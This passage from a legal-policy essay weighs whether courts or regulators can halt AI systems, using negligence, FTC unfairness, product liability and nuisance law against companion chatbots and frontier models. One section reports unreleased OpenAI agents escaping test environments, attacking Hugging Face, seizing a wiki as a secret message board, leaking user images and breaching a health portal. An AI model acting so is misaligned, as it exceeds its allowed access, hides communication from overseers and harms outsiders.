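| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1.05bn | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $0.4bn | $205m |

Under strict liability, the developer picks the basic programme, even though the comprehensive one is best for society. Under a negligence rule, the developer can avoid liability by taking reasonable care, so Ramakrishnan expects it to have a significant incentive to choose one of the better programmes.

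The numbers support him only in part. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable, the developer spends $50m and owes no damages, whereas it expects to lose $60m with the basic one. But if the court would accept only the comprehensive programme, the developer would have to spend another $190m to avoid $50m in expected damages, so it would do better to be negligent and risk bankruptcy.

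Victims suing for negligence must prove what a developer did wrong, which is hard in practice because most of the evidence and expertise is inside the company or close to it. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness when a model plainly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a child's suicide. He would also extend developers' duty of care to some financial and emotional harms that negligence law now largely does not cover.

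In 2024 he recommended building on tort law, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared and regulation might be premature. He now believes these capabilities are emerging and that independent experts or officials need legal power to check developers before harm occurs. One of his reasons is that a company that investigates its model's risks creates evidence for future plaintiffs, so the threat of liability can discourage the research that a court or legislature would need to weigh danger against value.

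### The unfairness test

Consumer protection law offers a test that can lead directly to an order to stop. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may act against a business practice as unfair if three things are true:

- The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

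An adult who knows that a chatbot invents facts can often check its answers, but a young child can't. Someone whose data an AI agent steals from a company she has never heard of can't protect herself either. The FTC can treat a small harm as substantial if it affects many people.

The benefits side of this test fits the case for a moratorium well, because it counts benefits to consumers and competition but not the company's profit. A developer could still argue that halting its new model would hurt competition by protecting its larger rivals. If the FTC wins, it can end the practice, as it did when it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition.

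The test is less suited to rare catastrophes. The FTC has long accepted that a significant risk of concrete harm can be enough, but a company would dispute whether a 1% chance of disaster makes injury "likely". States also have their own versions of the test. Florida's statute requires courts to give great weight to federal interpretations, though Florida courts have often used an older and looser test of whether a practice is immoral, unscrupulous or against public policy.

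### How to measure public value

All of these tests leave open how to measure value, and the method can change the answer.

Public value includes whatever users gain beyond the price they pay, plus benefits to people who pay nothing, such as patients whose doctor uses the system. The developer's profit is private. In the earlier example, the developer gained $2bn from its system and the public gained a further $1bn. If the expected harm were $2bn, it would exceed the public's gain but not the combined gain of $3bn. Economists would normally count the profit, because shareholders' welfare matters too. The argument for excluding it is that everyone else would bear a danger for the shareholders' benefit. The case for a halt is safest when the expected harm exceeds both figures, as the $10bn in the original example did.

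It is also easy to overstate what a halt would cost by counting a system's total value. If a developer has to withdraw its newest model, most users will turn to an older one, so the public loses only the difference. The same applies to the harm. A halt is worthwhile while it lasts if

H₁ − H₀ > B₁ − B₀

where H₁ and B₁ are the harm and public benefit with the system available, and H₀ and B₀ are the harm and benefit from whatever people would use instead.

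Suppose 100 million people each gain $300 a year from a new model and would gain $260 from the older one if the new one were halted. The new model's total benefit is $30bn a year, but halting it would cost the public only $4bn a year. If the new model does $6bn of harm a year and the older one would do $1bn in its place, the halt prevents $5bn of harm and is worth its cost. If the older one would do $3bn of harm, the halt prevents $3bn, which is less than it costs.

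The comparison depends on what the halt covers. If it also covered the older models, users would lose most of the $30bn. If it covered only one company, users might move to a rival's equally dangerous model, and the halt would achieve very little.

A moratorium delays future benefits rather than destroying them. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of leading to a drug that would save 10,000 lives a year and that nobody would find otherwise. A one-year halt would mean 1,000 more deaths in expectation, however many decades the drug stayed in use. But a halt may only delay the danger too. If the model is just as unsafe when the halt ends, the public has gained only a year without the risk. Most of the value of a moratorium on a catastrophic risk therefore comes from what people learn or fix while it lasts.

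A simple total of harms and benefits also doesn't show who bears the risk. An adult who takes up a dangerous hobby accepts the danger in return for the enjoyment, but a bystander hasn't agreed to the risk and may gain nothing from it. It is reasonable to give more weight to harm that people can't avoid, especially if they are children or no payment could make up for the harm.

### Five systems compared

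| System | What the public would lose | Danger, and who bears it | Case for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps that undress people in photographs | Almost nothing | Humiliation and blackmail of people who never used the app | Easy |
| Chatbot toys | A little | Unsuitable talk with children too young to judge it | Fairly good, since a mistaken halt costs little |
| Companion chatbots for minors | Something of value to lonely teenagers | Alleged suicides among minors | Good, if users don't move to equally risky chatbots |
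| General-purpose frontier model | A great deal, across thousands of uses | Everything from bad advice to catastrophe, for almost everyone | Hard |
| Frontier model in training | Little today, perhaps much later | Attacks on outsiders and possibly catastrophe | Better than for the same model after release |

A moratorium is easy to justify for apps that turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, because they have so little value to weigh against the harm. The user's enjoyment usually depends on the victim's lack of consent, so it deserves little or no weight. People with legitimate reasons to edit pictures can use other software. The victims can't protect themselves, since all the user needs is a photograph. Their humiliation clearly outweighs a benefit close to zero, even without a dollar estimate of the harm.

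Yet these apps would probably fail both Restatement tests, because the harm they do isn't physical. The unfairness test fits them much better, and it doesn't require the injured people to be the company's customers. In 2015, for example, the FTC used it against the owner of a website that posted women's intimate photographs without their consent. Because these apps are unlikely ever to become worth having, a prohibition would suit them better than a moratorium.

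A legislature can act on weaker evidence of danger when the public would lose little by waiting for a product. One example is a chatbot toy, a doll or stuffed animal that uses a language model to talk with a child. It might bring up sex or weapons, or a child might become too attached to it. Evidence of lasting harm would take years to collect. But the child has other toys, and any educational benefit can wait for a year or two of testing.

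Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, offer more. Some lonely teenagers may value them greatly, and a sudden halt could hurt those who rely on them. The alleged harm is also much worse. Several families have sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, over harm to their children. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let one of these suits, over a teenager's suicide, proceed. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and four others in January 2026, according to a report that Ramakrishnan cites, so these cases produced no verdicts on what caused the harm.

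The number of deaths needed to justify a halt may be small. Suppose a million minors use these chatbots and each gains $100 a year compared with the next best alternative, for a total of $100m a year. Henson reports that the Consumer Product Safety Commission values preventing one death at $8.7m, so preventing twelve deaths a year would be worth more than that total.

However, the halt has to prevent those deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable steps. If teenagers who lost their companion chatbots would have the same conversations with general-purpose ones, halting only companion chatbots would save few lives.

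General-purpose frontier models are hard to weigh because their benefits are as widespread as their dangers, and often come from the same ability. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the companies that repair them and the criminals who exploit them. Ramakrishnan says it is still unclear which side gains more. The benefits also go largely to people other than the developer, so the developer's revenue and profit don't measure them well.

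The danger is even harder to estimate, because there is no record of past catastrophes that could settle how likely one is. Suppose halting the newest model would cost the public $4bn a year, and the model could cause a catastrophe that does $1tn of harm. The halt breaks even if the chance of catastrophe is 0.4% a year, so people should support it if they think the chance is 2% and oppose it if they think the chance is 0.1%.

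Ramakrishnan advises against weighing danger and value so broadly. Releasing a model that diagnoses illnesses is probably good for society even if releasing fully autonomous agents is not. Halting particular capabilities, or public access to them, would give up much less value than halting the whole model. This won't always work, because it may be impossible to remove a dangerous ability without damaging a useful one.

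A frontier model still in training has hardly any public value yet because nobody outside the company can use it, but it can already harm the public. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes how powerful unreleased models broke out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. In the most serious case, 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has since admitted that its agents took over a German wiki to use as a secret message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and broke into a private Australian government health portal.

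Delaying such a model by six months would still cost the public about $2bn if the model would bring them $4bn a year once released. If safety work during the halt cut the chance of a $1tn catastrophe from 1% to 0.7%, it would reduce the expected loss by $3bn, more than the halt cost. The halt probably wouldn't be worth its cost if the developer did no safety work, or if a rival released an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

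On these grounds, Florida's request to halt new models is easier to defend than an order to withdraw ChatGPT would be. Its demand for guardrails also gives OpenAI a reason to reduce the danger during the halt.

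## Condemning a whole class of products

If one company's chatbot is dangerous because the company left out a safeguard that its rivals use, a court can deal with that company. Stopping every developer makes sense only when the danger comes from the type of product itself. In the 1980s, courts in three American states decided that a product could be defective even if nobody knew how to make a safer one. The states' legislatures soon undid most of this.

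### What makes a design defective

Someone hurt by a product can usually sue its maker without proving carelessness, but she has to show that the product was defective. That is easy if a bicycle left the factory without a bolt, because the other bicycles have one. A design defect is harder to show because every unit has it, so the court needs some standard other than the maker's design.

One standard, from section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, is based on what consumers expect. InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness* reproduces the section with its drafters' examples. Whiskey is unreasonably dangerous if it contains a dangerous amount of fusel oil, but not merely because it makes people drunk, since ordinary drinkers know that it will.

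This consumer-expectations test protects sellers of products with familiar dangers and gives little guidance on new dangers. For example, few people have a settled expectation of what an AI agent will do when left to finish a task overnight. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half the states have dropped or restricted the test.

Those states prefer the risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Courts often use seven factors:

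1. the product's usefulness to the user and to the public as a whole
2. how likely it is to cause injury, and how serious the injury would be
3. whether a safer substitute would meet the same need
4. whether the maker could remove the danger without making the product useless or too expensive
5. whether users can avoid the danger by taking care
6. whether users are likely to know about the danger
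7. whether the maker could spread the loss through its prices or insurance

The maker's profit is not on the list, so the test comes close to weighing public danger against public value. But in practice, most courts compare the product with a safer version of itself. Section 2 of the 1997 Restatement (Third) on products liability normally requires the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the risk.

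The Louisiana Revised Statutes' *Unreasonably dangerous in design* (2021) set out the comparison most exactly. An alternative design must have existed that could have prevented the damage, and

p × h > c + u

where p is the likelihood that the actual design would cause the damage, h the gravity of the damage, c the burden on the manufacturer of adopting the alternative, and u any usefulness lost by adopting it.

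Suppose a companion chatbot brings its users $40m of benefit a year and does $50m of harm. Age checks and a better response to users in crisis would prevent $40m of the harm, cost $3m, and reduce the benefit by $5m. The design is defective because the $40m of harm prevented exceeds the $8m in costs and lost benefit. But the safer version would bring $35m of benefit for $10m of harm and $3m of costs, so there is no reason to halt companion chatbots as a class.

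Now suppose nobody knows how to build those safeguards. The chatbot does more harm than good, yet its victims lose under the Louisiana formula because they can't point to an alternative design. Category liability would let them win by comparing the product with having no such product.

### A pool, a revolver and asbestos

In May 1974, Gary O'Brien, aged 23, went uninvited to a house in New Jersey and dived into a backyard pool about three and a half feet deep. His hands slid apart on the vinyl bottom and he hit his head. He argued that above-ground pools should not be lined with slippery vinyl, although his expert knew of none lined with anything else. The manufacturer's expert replied that the slipperiness made the pool safer by letting a diver's arms glide, which keeps the head off the bottom.

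In *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp* (1983), the Supreme Court of New Jersey ordered a new trial for a man hurt diving into a swimming pool. The trial judge had let the jury consider only the pool's warning, a decal that told people not to dive. The jury put 85% of the fault on O'Brien, which barred him from recovering anything. The Supreme Court said a jury could find the pool defective if its risks outweighed its usefulness, even if there was no other way to make it. The court thought that some products are "so dangerous and of such little use" that the manufacturer should bear the cost of the harm, and that this cost might keep those products off the market.

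The court ruled on what a jury may decide. It did not say that the pools were defective, and it warned that O'Brien might still lose.

Maryland's highest court went further two years later in *Kelley v. R.G. Industries, Inc.* (1985). A robber had shot Olen Kelley at the grocery store where he worked, and Kelley sued the revolver's German manufacturer. The court first rejected every existing theory of liability. It found that the revolver had met consumer expectations, because a buyer expects a gun to fire bullets, and it refused to apply the risk-utility test to a product that had worked as intended. It also held that in Maryland only an owner or occupier of land can be liable for an abnormally dangerous activity, a limit that would defeat most such claims against AI developers there.

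The court then created a new form of strict liability for one category of handgun, the "Saturday Night Special". These guns were cheap, short-barreled and easy to hide, but too inaccurate and unreliable for police work, sport or protecting a home. They were useful mainly to criminals. Anyone who made or sold one would have to compensate an innocent person shot with it in a crime.

The judges relied partly on legislation to assess the value of Saturday Night Specials. Congress had restricted imports of handguns unsuited to sport in 1968, and Maryland's legislature had listed the legitimate reasons for carrying a handgun. The court concluded that both legislatures saw little or no legitimate purpose in these guns. This reliance on legislative judgment is the most defensible part of the decision. A court could do something similar with apps that turn photographs of people into fake nudes, because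 Congress made it a crime in 2025 to publish such fakes of a real person without consent. But a court could find no similar legislative judgment against general-purpose AI models.

The broadest of the three rulings concerned asbestos. Samuel Halphen died of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung. His widow said he had been exposed to Johns-Manville's asbestos products in a Texas shipyard in 1945 and later in the Air Force. A federal appeals court asked Louisiana's judges whether a manufacturer could be liable for a danger it could not have known about.

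The Supreme Court of Louisiana's *Halphen v. Johns-Manville Sales Corp* (1986) held that a whole class of products could be condemned as "unreasonably dangerous per se." A product meets that test if a reasonable person would conclude that its actual danger outweighs its usefulness, whether or not anyone could have foreseen the danger. Only the benefits the product actually delivered count, not those expected when it went on sale. The court wanted manufacturers to look for every possible danger before selling anything, and it wanted to spare juries an argument about what scientists knew in a given year. Louisiana already held dog owners liable for a dog's first bite, and the judges saw no reason to treat manufacturers more leniently.

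One dissenting judge thought it unfair to presume that a company knew what nobody could have known.

*Halphen* would help victims of AI systems that behave in ways their developers cannot predict, because a developer could not escape liability by showing that no one foresaw the behavior. But the test depends on hindsight. By the time of the trial, Halphen was dead and doctors knew what asbestos does to lungs. A judge or legislator who wants to halt a model before it causes a catastrophe has to forecast both its danger and its value.

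### What the legislatures did

Toke (1996), in *Categorical Liability for Manifestly Unreasonable Designs*, found only three instances of American courts accepting category liability, and legislatures had overridden all three.

Louisiana's 1988 statute allows a product to be found unreasonably dangerous only because of its construction, its design, an inadequate warning or a broken promise about its qualities, according to ATRA's *Product Liability Reform*, a summary by an association that campaigns for limits on lawsuits. The statute omits the "per se" category and requires an alternative design for a design claim. A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that it could not have known of the dangerous characteristic. The statute applied from September 1, 1988, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (1994) still used the older law for a claim that arose before then.

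In 1988, Maryland's legislature abolished the liability that *Kelley* had created and set up a board to decide which handguns companies may sell in the state. Voters upheld the law in a referendum. The board considers much the same features as the court had, including how easily a gun can be hidden, how accurate it is, and whether it is useful for sport, self-protection or police work. The legislature thus agreed with the court that some handguns were not worth having, but it had a board decide which ones before they were sold, rather than a jury after a shooting.

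New Jersey kept a small part of *O'Brien*. Its 1987 act, in the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Exemptions from liability* (2020), protects a manufacturer if no practical and feasible alternative design would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function. The manufacturer loses that protection if the judge finds, on clear and convincing evidence, that all of these are true:

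- The product is egregiously unsafe or ultra-hazardous.
- Ordinary users cannot reasonably be expected to know its risks, or it could seriously injure other people.
- It has little or no usefulness.

This provision is probably the closest that an American statute on product defects comes to the phrase "grave public danger without corresponding public value", but it is very narrow. The Supreme Court of New Jersey noted in *Roberts v. Rich Foods, Inc* (1995) that a state senate committee expected judges to use it "only in genuinely extraordinary cases". The committee's examples were a deadly toy for young children and a product marketed for use in dangerous crimes.

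A plaintiff who proves all of this can still lose, because the exception removes only one of the manufacturer's defenses. The manufacturer also escapes liability if the danger is an inherent characteristic that an ordinary user would recognize. Read literally, this defense would protect the seller of a product marketed for crime, since its buyers know what it does. A court would presumably try to avoid that result, because it would contradict one of the committee's own examples.

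The Restatement (Third) contains a similar exception for a "manifestly unreasonable design". Toke traces it to an amendment that a plaintiffs' lawyer proposed in 1994. It was comment d in the 1995 draft and is comment e in the final version. Toke wanted the exception removed, fearing that lawyers would use it against cigarettes, alcohol, trampolines and above-ground pools until little was left of the alternative-design requirement.

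The drafters kept it but illustrated it with a very modest example, a toy gun that fires hard pellets fast enough to injure children. If a court compares this gun with toy guns in general, one that fires water or soft pellets is a safer alternative, and the ordinary rule applies. If the court compares it only with realistic toy guns that fire hard pellets, no safer alternative exists. The court may still condemn the toy if its danger so far exceeds its negligible value that no reasonable person who knew the facts would let a child use it.

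### Whether courts can judge a whole category

James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the law professors who drafted the products Restatement, had attacked category liability in a 1991 article. As Toke summarizes it, they argued that a victim would need to show only that the product caused her injury, which would turn manufacturers into insurers. They also thought courts were the wrong bodies to decide whether society should have a type of product at all.

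A court that judges a whole category of products has to settle many connected questions. If liability made backyard pools too expensive, some children would swim in ponds without a lifeguard, and a court that counted only pool accidents would get the answer wrong. Justice Schreiber, dissenting in *O'Brien*, complained that the plaintiff had offered no evidence on how many families used these pools, how many accidents happened in them, or how liability would affect their price.

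Schreiber objected mainly to letting juries decide. A jury's verdict sets no precedent, so one jury might condemn vinyl-bottomed pools and another might clear them a month later. He accepted that a judge could hold a manufacturer liable for a product with no defect. His example was a toy gun that fires hard rubber pellets, much like the example the Restatement later used. New Jersey's legislature seems to have shared his concern about juries, since it had the judge make the three findings.

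The majority in *O'Brien* replied that under Schreiber's approach a seller could protect itself with a warning label, however many people its product killed. Ellen Wertheimer, a law professor, argued in 1994 that category liability only extends the ordinary test for defects to a whole type of product. Carl Bogus, who had argued for holding handgun makers liable, defended category liability in *War on the Common Law* (1995) as a proper use of the power judges have always had to develop tort law.

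Wertheimer is right that the weighing is similar whether a court is judging one design or a whole class of products, but judging a class requires much broader evidence. A court can decide whether a pool should have had a rougher bottom after hearing from two engineers. It can't decide whether the country should have above-ground pools without knowing what millions of people would do without them. Henderson and Twerski therefore have the better argument for products in wide use, and general-purpose AI models are among the most widely useful products. Their argument is much weaker for products of trivial value, because a judge can see without a national survey that a toy that blinds children is not worth having.

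Even where Bogus and Wertheimer are right, a winning plaintiff gets damages, not a halt.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

This law applies only if the AI system is a product. Courts have traditionally thought of products as physical things and have been reluctant to treat the ideas in a book as a product, even when someone acts on them and gets hurt. A chatbot resembles both a physical product and a book, because a company designs and sells it like an appliance, but it delivers mostly words.

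In May 2025, the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida suit over a teenager's suicide, divided the claims. She treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of a check on users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas and expression in its conversations. The company's argument that the chatbot's output was protected speech was a separate issue. The distinction makes sense, but many cases will involve both design and expression. If a chatbot encourages a lonely boy to think of it as his girlfriend, the harm comes through its words, but its designers may have trained it to talk that way.

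Her early ruling addressed whether the suit could go ahead, and no appeals court reviewed it because the case settled in January 2026. In October 2026 OpenAI denied that its chatbot is a product. The court hearing Florida's suit against the company, which includes a design-defect claim, may have to decide whether it is one. Congress could also resolve the question by passing the Hawley-Durbin bill.

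The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a victim does not have to propose a safer design. When technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, the court can presume one if it seems likely. The directive only makes companies pay for certain harms to individuals, and it does not let a judge halt a class of systems. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

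A more basic obstacle to halting development is that Section 402A applies to someone who "sells" a product, and the New Jersey and Louisiana statutes judge a product as it was when it left the manufacturer's control. A model still in training has not been sold to anyone. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they were not a product that anyone had bought. Product liability might therefore cover the release of a dangerous model, but it offers little support for Florida's request to stop OpenAI from developing new ones.

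### What counts as the category

For a model that is on sale, the result can depend on how broadly the court describes it, as with the toy gun. Suppose a companion chatbot has encouraged a 13-year-old to harm himself. If the category is chatbots, it includes homework helpers and translators, and nobody could say it has little or no usefulness. If the category is companion chatbots for minors, the value is smaller but still real to some lonely teenagers. If the category is companion chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves, it has no value, but a chatbot without that trait is an obvious alternative design, so the plaintiff would have an ordinary claim against one company.

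Category liability therefore fits only a product whose selling point is also what makes it dangerous. An app that undresses people in photographs is an example, because without that ability it would be an ordinary photo editor. But Section 402A doesn't cover its victims' humiliation, so a chatbot sold to criminals for writing malware would be a better candidate if the malware damaged property or injured someone. Both products are so hard to defend that their makers are unlikely to stay and face a product liability trial.

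*Kelley* offers a sensible way to draw the boundary. The court refused to define Saturday Night Specials by size alone, because plainclothes police officers need small guns too. A plaintiff had to show other evidence, such as low cost or poor workmanship, before a jury could consider the case. A court dealing with AI could likewise refuse to condemn models merely because they can find flaws in software, since security researchers need them to do that. It could also consider who buys the model, how the seller advertises it, and whether the model refuses obviously criminal requests.

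### Whether a safeguarded model is an alternative design

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, add filters that block them, or limit its most dangerous abilities to vetted customers. If a version with such protections would have prevented the harm, it looks like an alternative design. This helps someone suing over the unprotected version, but it weakens the case for a moratorium because it suggests developers could sell the safer version instead.

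The developer might reply that the safeguards would spoil the product. *Roberts* suggests how a court could respond. A truck driver speeding through a construction zone was typing into an on-board computer when he caused a pile-up that left Anita Roberts paraplegic. The maker admitted that it could have made the computer work only when the truck was parked. It had left the computer usable on the move for the driver's convenience. The jury found no defect, but an appeals court thought that convenience and slightly better records did not justify the danger.

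The Supreme Court of New Jersey tied the question to the product's intended use. A carving knife needs a sharp blade, so no one can remove its danger. The ability to write malware is similarly essential to a tool for professional security testers, but not to a homework helper. The developer of a general-purpose model will say that every ability is part of the intended use, and a court will have to decide how much weight to give that claim.

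A seller does not have to include every available safeguard. In 2025, a New Jersey appeals court held that a 2016 Honda CR-V was not defective merely because it lacked systems that warn a driver who drifts out of lane and steer the car back. The judges reasoned that the car was safe and fit for driving without them. An AI company could cite this decision when a rival's model has a better filter, but it would be less persuasive if the company's own model was unsafe for ordinary use without such a filter.

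The plaintiff must also show that the safeguard would have worked. If users can easily get around a model's refusals with prompts, or remove them from a model they have downloaded, a version with the safeguard might have caused the same harm. The New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions, *Design Defect* (1999), treat a reasonable safer design as the usual issue and reserve the other risk-utility factors for unusual cases. A victim who cannot identify a working safeguard would have one of those unusual cases, and the state's 1987 act would probably defeat it.

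A developer's inability to make its model safe with reasonable care counts in favor of strict liability under the older test for abnormally dangerous activities, but it can be a complete defense under the product statutes of New Jersey and Louisiana. In those states, a company whose model has a dangerous flaw that nobody knows how to fix is better off than one that ignored a known fix.

New Jersey's exception was meant for such products, but it requires that the product have little or no usefulness. A frontier model would be too useful to meet that requirement, even if its danger were many times greater than its value. A legislature that borrowed the exception for a moratorium would need to replace the requirement with a comparison of harm and benefit. It could authorize a halt when no known safeguard makes the class acceptably safe and the expected harm clearly exceeds what the public would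 lose by waiting.

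## Asking a court to stop a danger before it does more harm

A person who wins a product liability case gets money, but the company can usually keep doing what harmed her unless she also gets an injunction. In April 2026, a woman suing OpenAI in San Francisco said that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had fed his delusions about her. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing three weeks later, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Florida wants a judge to use the same kind of power to stop OpenAI from developing new models.

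### What a judge has to find

Before granting an injunction, a court will normally want to know five things:

1. Has the defendant committed a legal wrong or, if the trial is still to come, will the plaintiff probably win?
2. Will the plaintiff suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that a later judgment cannot undo?
3. Would damages be an inadequate substitute?
4. Would refusing the order hurt the plaintiff more than granting it would hurt the defendant?
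5. Is the order consistent with the public interest?

For temporary orders, federal courts treat the third question as part of the second. A document from a federal suit against OpenAI (Docket Alarm, 2025) states the resulting four-part test and adds that the plaintiff must make "a clear showing" on each part.

The San Francisco order was easy to justify on these terms. The woman named one dangerous user, she said the danger was immediate, and money would not have made up for an attack. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order placed almost no burden on the company.

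Irreparable harm must be likely as well as serious. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training because the sonar might injure whales. The lower courts had ruled that a possibility of irreparable harm was enough. The Supreme Court disagreed, and it also found that the public interest in training sailors outweighed the harm the groups alleged.

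Judge Richard Posner expressed the decision as a formula in a 1986 case, *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products*. A judge should grant a temporary injunction if

P × A > (1 − P) × B

where P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, A the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and B the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. A judge can add the public's losses to either side.

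Suppose a six-month halt to a new model would cost its developer and the public $3bn, and refusing it would expose the public to $10bn of expected harm. The halt is worth ordering if the state has more than a 23% chance of winning at trial. If the expected harm is $1bn, the state needs more than a 75% chance.

A weak legal claim can therefore be enough when the danger is very large, at least for judges who follow Posner. Many other judges require that the plaintiff be likely to win. Even under Posner's formula, however great the danger, the judge has to refuse an injunction if no law forbids what the developer is doing, because P is then zero.

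Judges also want evidence about the particular case. In a case published by the Vermont Judiciary, a man asked a court to stop software updates that he claimed would destroy four "autonomous presences". The court noted that the state's rules require an affidavit with specific facts that clearly show immediate and irreparable injury. A state attorney who relied only on general warnings about AI would have trouble meeting that standard.

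### Public nuisance

A private plaintiff can usually ask a court to stop only what injures her. Public nuisance law lets a state attorney general sue on everyone's behalf over unreasonable interference with a right common to the public, such as the right to use a highway or breathe clean air. Under the Restatement (Second), a court can find interference unreasonable because it significantly threatens public health or safety, violates a statute, or has lasting effects. Many courts also weigh the harm against the usefulness of the defendant's conduct.

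Nuisance is a natural basis for a halt because the claim concerns continuing danger to the public, and the traditional remedy is abatement, which means ending the nuisance. But a court that finds a nuisance doesn't always close the business causing it, as three cases from the 1970s and early 1980s show.

In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970), neighbors of a cement plant near Albany complained of dust, smoke and vibration. New York's highest court agreed that the plant was a private nuisance because it injured them as landowners. But the plant had cost more than $45m and employed over 300 people, while the neighbors' permanent losses came to $185,000, so the court let it stay open if it paid for those losses.

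The judges considered giving the company 18 months to find a way to control the dust. They decided against it because the solution would probably have to come from research across the whole cement industry, which no single company could direct. Judge Jasen, dissenting, would have set the deadline. He thought that once the company had paid, it would have no reason to look for a solution.

An order that stopped one AI developer until it could guarantee control of its models would raise the same problem. The developer might be unable to work out the science alone, so a temporary halt could become permanent. Jasen's point is also good, because a deadline gives a company more reason to do research than damages it has already paid. A judge could address both concerns by requiring precautions the company can take, such as outside checks on the isolation of its test systems.

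In *Spur Industries v. Del E. Webb Development Co.* (1972), the Arizona Supreme Court ordered a cattle feedlot to shut or move, but made the developer that had sued cover the feedlot's reasonable costs. Spur ran the feedlot in farmland outside Phoenix. Webb then built a retirement town, Sun City, closer and closer to it, until the flies and the smell made some of Webb's lots impossible to sell. The court ruled against Spur because the feedlot endangered the residents' health, and made Webb pay because it had brought the residents there.

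Calabresi and Melamed described the same arrangement as a theoretical possibility that year. Compensating the company for halting is useful when a halt is good for the public but unfair to the company. AI developers have a weak claim to compensation, since the public was there before the danger. A company that loses money because of a mistaken temporary order has a stronger claim. Private plaintiffs normally post a bond to cover that loss, but Florida's court rules let a judge excuse the state from posting one.

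*Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981) is the best precedent for a court-ordered halt. SCA buried toxic chemical waste beside an Illinois village, above an abandoned coal mine. It had permits from the state's environmental agency, and its experts said the site was safe. The villagers' experts expected the ground to sink, which could let chemicals escape into the soil and water. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the landfill and remove the waste.

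The judges accepted that society needs somewhere to put chemical waste. They objected to burying it at this site, so their order closed one landfill and left others open. An order against a particular way of training models would similarly let developers train models in other ways, whereas an order against all training would not.

Boomer and Wilsonville are consistent if one looks at the harm. Money could fairly compensate a handful of landowners for dust, but it could not restore a village's poisoned ground. A judge deciding between payment and a halt for an AI system should therefore ask whether money could make up for the harm. Payment could make up for a chatbot's bad tax advice, but there is a stronger case for halting a model that might help someone start an epidemic.

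### Harm that has not happened yet

Much of the harm in Wilsonville had not yet happened. Lawyers call a threatened harm like this an anticipatory nuisance, and courts have always been wary of it, because a judge who closes a business over a prediction may be closing a harmless one. The majority found it "highly probable" that the landfill would injure the public and saw no reason to wait until it did.

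Few people could show that an AI catastrophe is highly probable. A 1% chance of a $1tn loss would fall far short of that standard, although the expected loss is $10bn. Justice Ryan, who agreed with the result in Wilsonville, thought the majority's standard was too strict and would have let a court act on a lower probability when the possible harm is more severe.

Ryan's rule is much better for rare catastrophes because it comes close to comparing expected harm with the cost of preventing it. It also gives judges wide discretion. Anyone can describe an extreme disaster and attach a small probability to it, so a court following Ryan would need good evidence that the probability was more than a guess.

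A dispute over Lake Superior shows how a court can handle that uncertainty. The Reserve Mining Company dumped about 67,000 tons of waste rock containing fibers resembling asbestos into the lake every day. The lake supplied drinking water to nearby cities, and nobody knew whether swallowing the fibers caused cancer. In April 1974, a federal judge ordered the company to stop at once, which would have put around 3,000 people out of work. An appeals court suspended the order within days.

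In its main decision, in 1975, the appeals court found that the fibers gave reasonable cause for medical concern but that no harm was imminent. It gave Reserve a reasonable time to switch to disposal on land, and the company stopped dumping waste in the lake in 1980.

The compromise kept people employed and eventually removed the danger, but it let the fibers keep entering the lake for about five more years. That delay was tolerable because the risk grew slowly with exposure. A similar delay would be a poor approach for AI systems that become much more capable within a year, because a developer could train several generations of them while it worked on the precautions.

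### Nuisance claims against products

The landfill and mine cases concerned activities in particular places. Since the 1990s, states and cities have also brought public nuisance claims over products, including guns, lead paint and opioids. Courts disagree about whether public nuisance law covers such claims.

In *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465m judgment over the company's marketing of opioid painkillers. It gave three reasons. The state had not shown interference with a right the public shares, as opposed to injuries to many individuals. Johnson & Johnson no longer controlled the pills after selling them, so it could not stop the harm. And upholding the judgment might make a manufacturer liable forever for anything people did with its products.

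The Ohio Supreme Court reached a similar result in December 2024, when it held that the state's product liability act had abolished nuisance claims based on the sale of a product. Two counties had won $650m from pharmacy chains on such a claim. But in October 2025, a federal appeals court revived a nuisance suit by a West Virginia city and county against three opioid distributors.

Miami-Dade County sued gun manufacturers and asked for an order that would make them redesign their guns. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), a Florida appeals court upheld the dismissal and criticized the county for trying to regulate guns through the courts. OpenAI could make much the same objection to a request that a judge supervise how it builds models.

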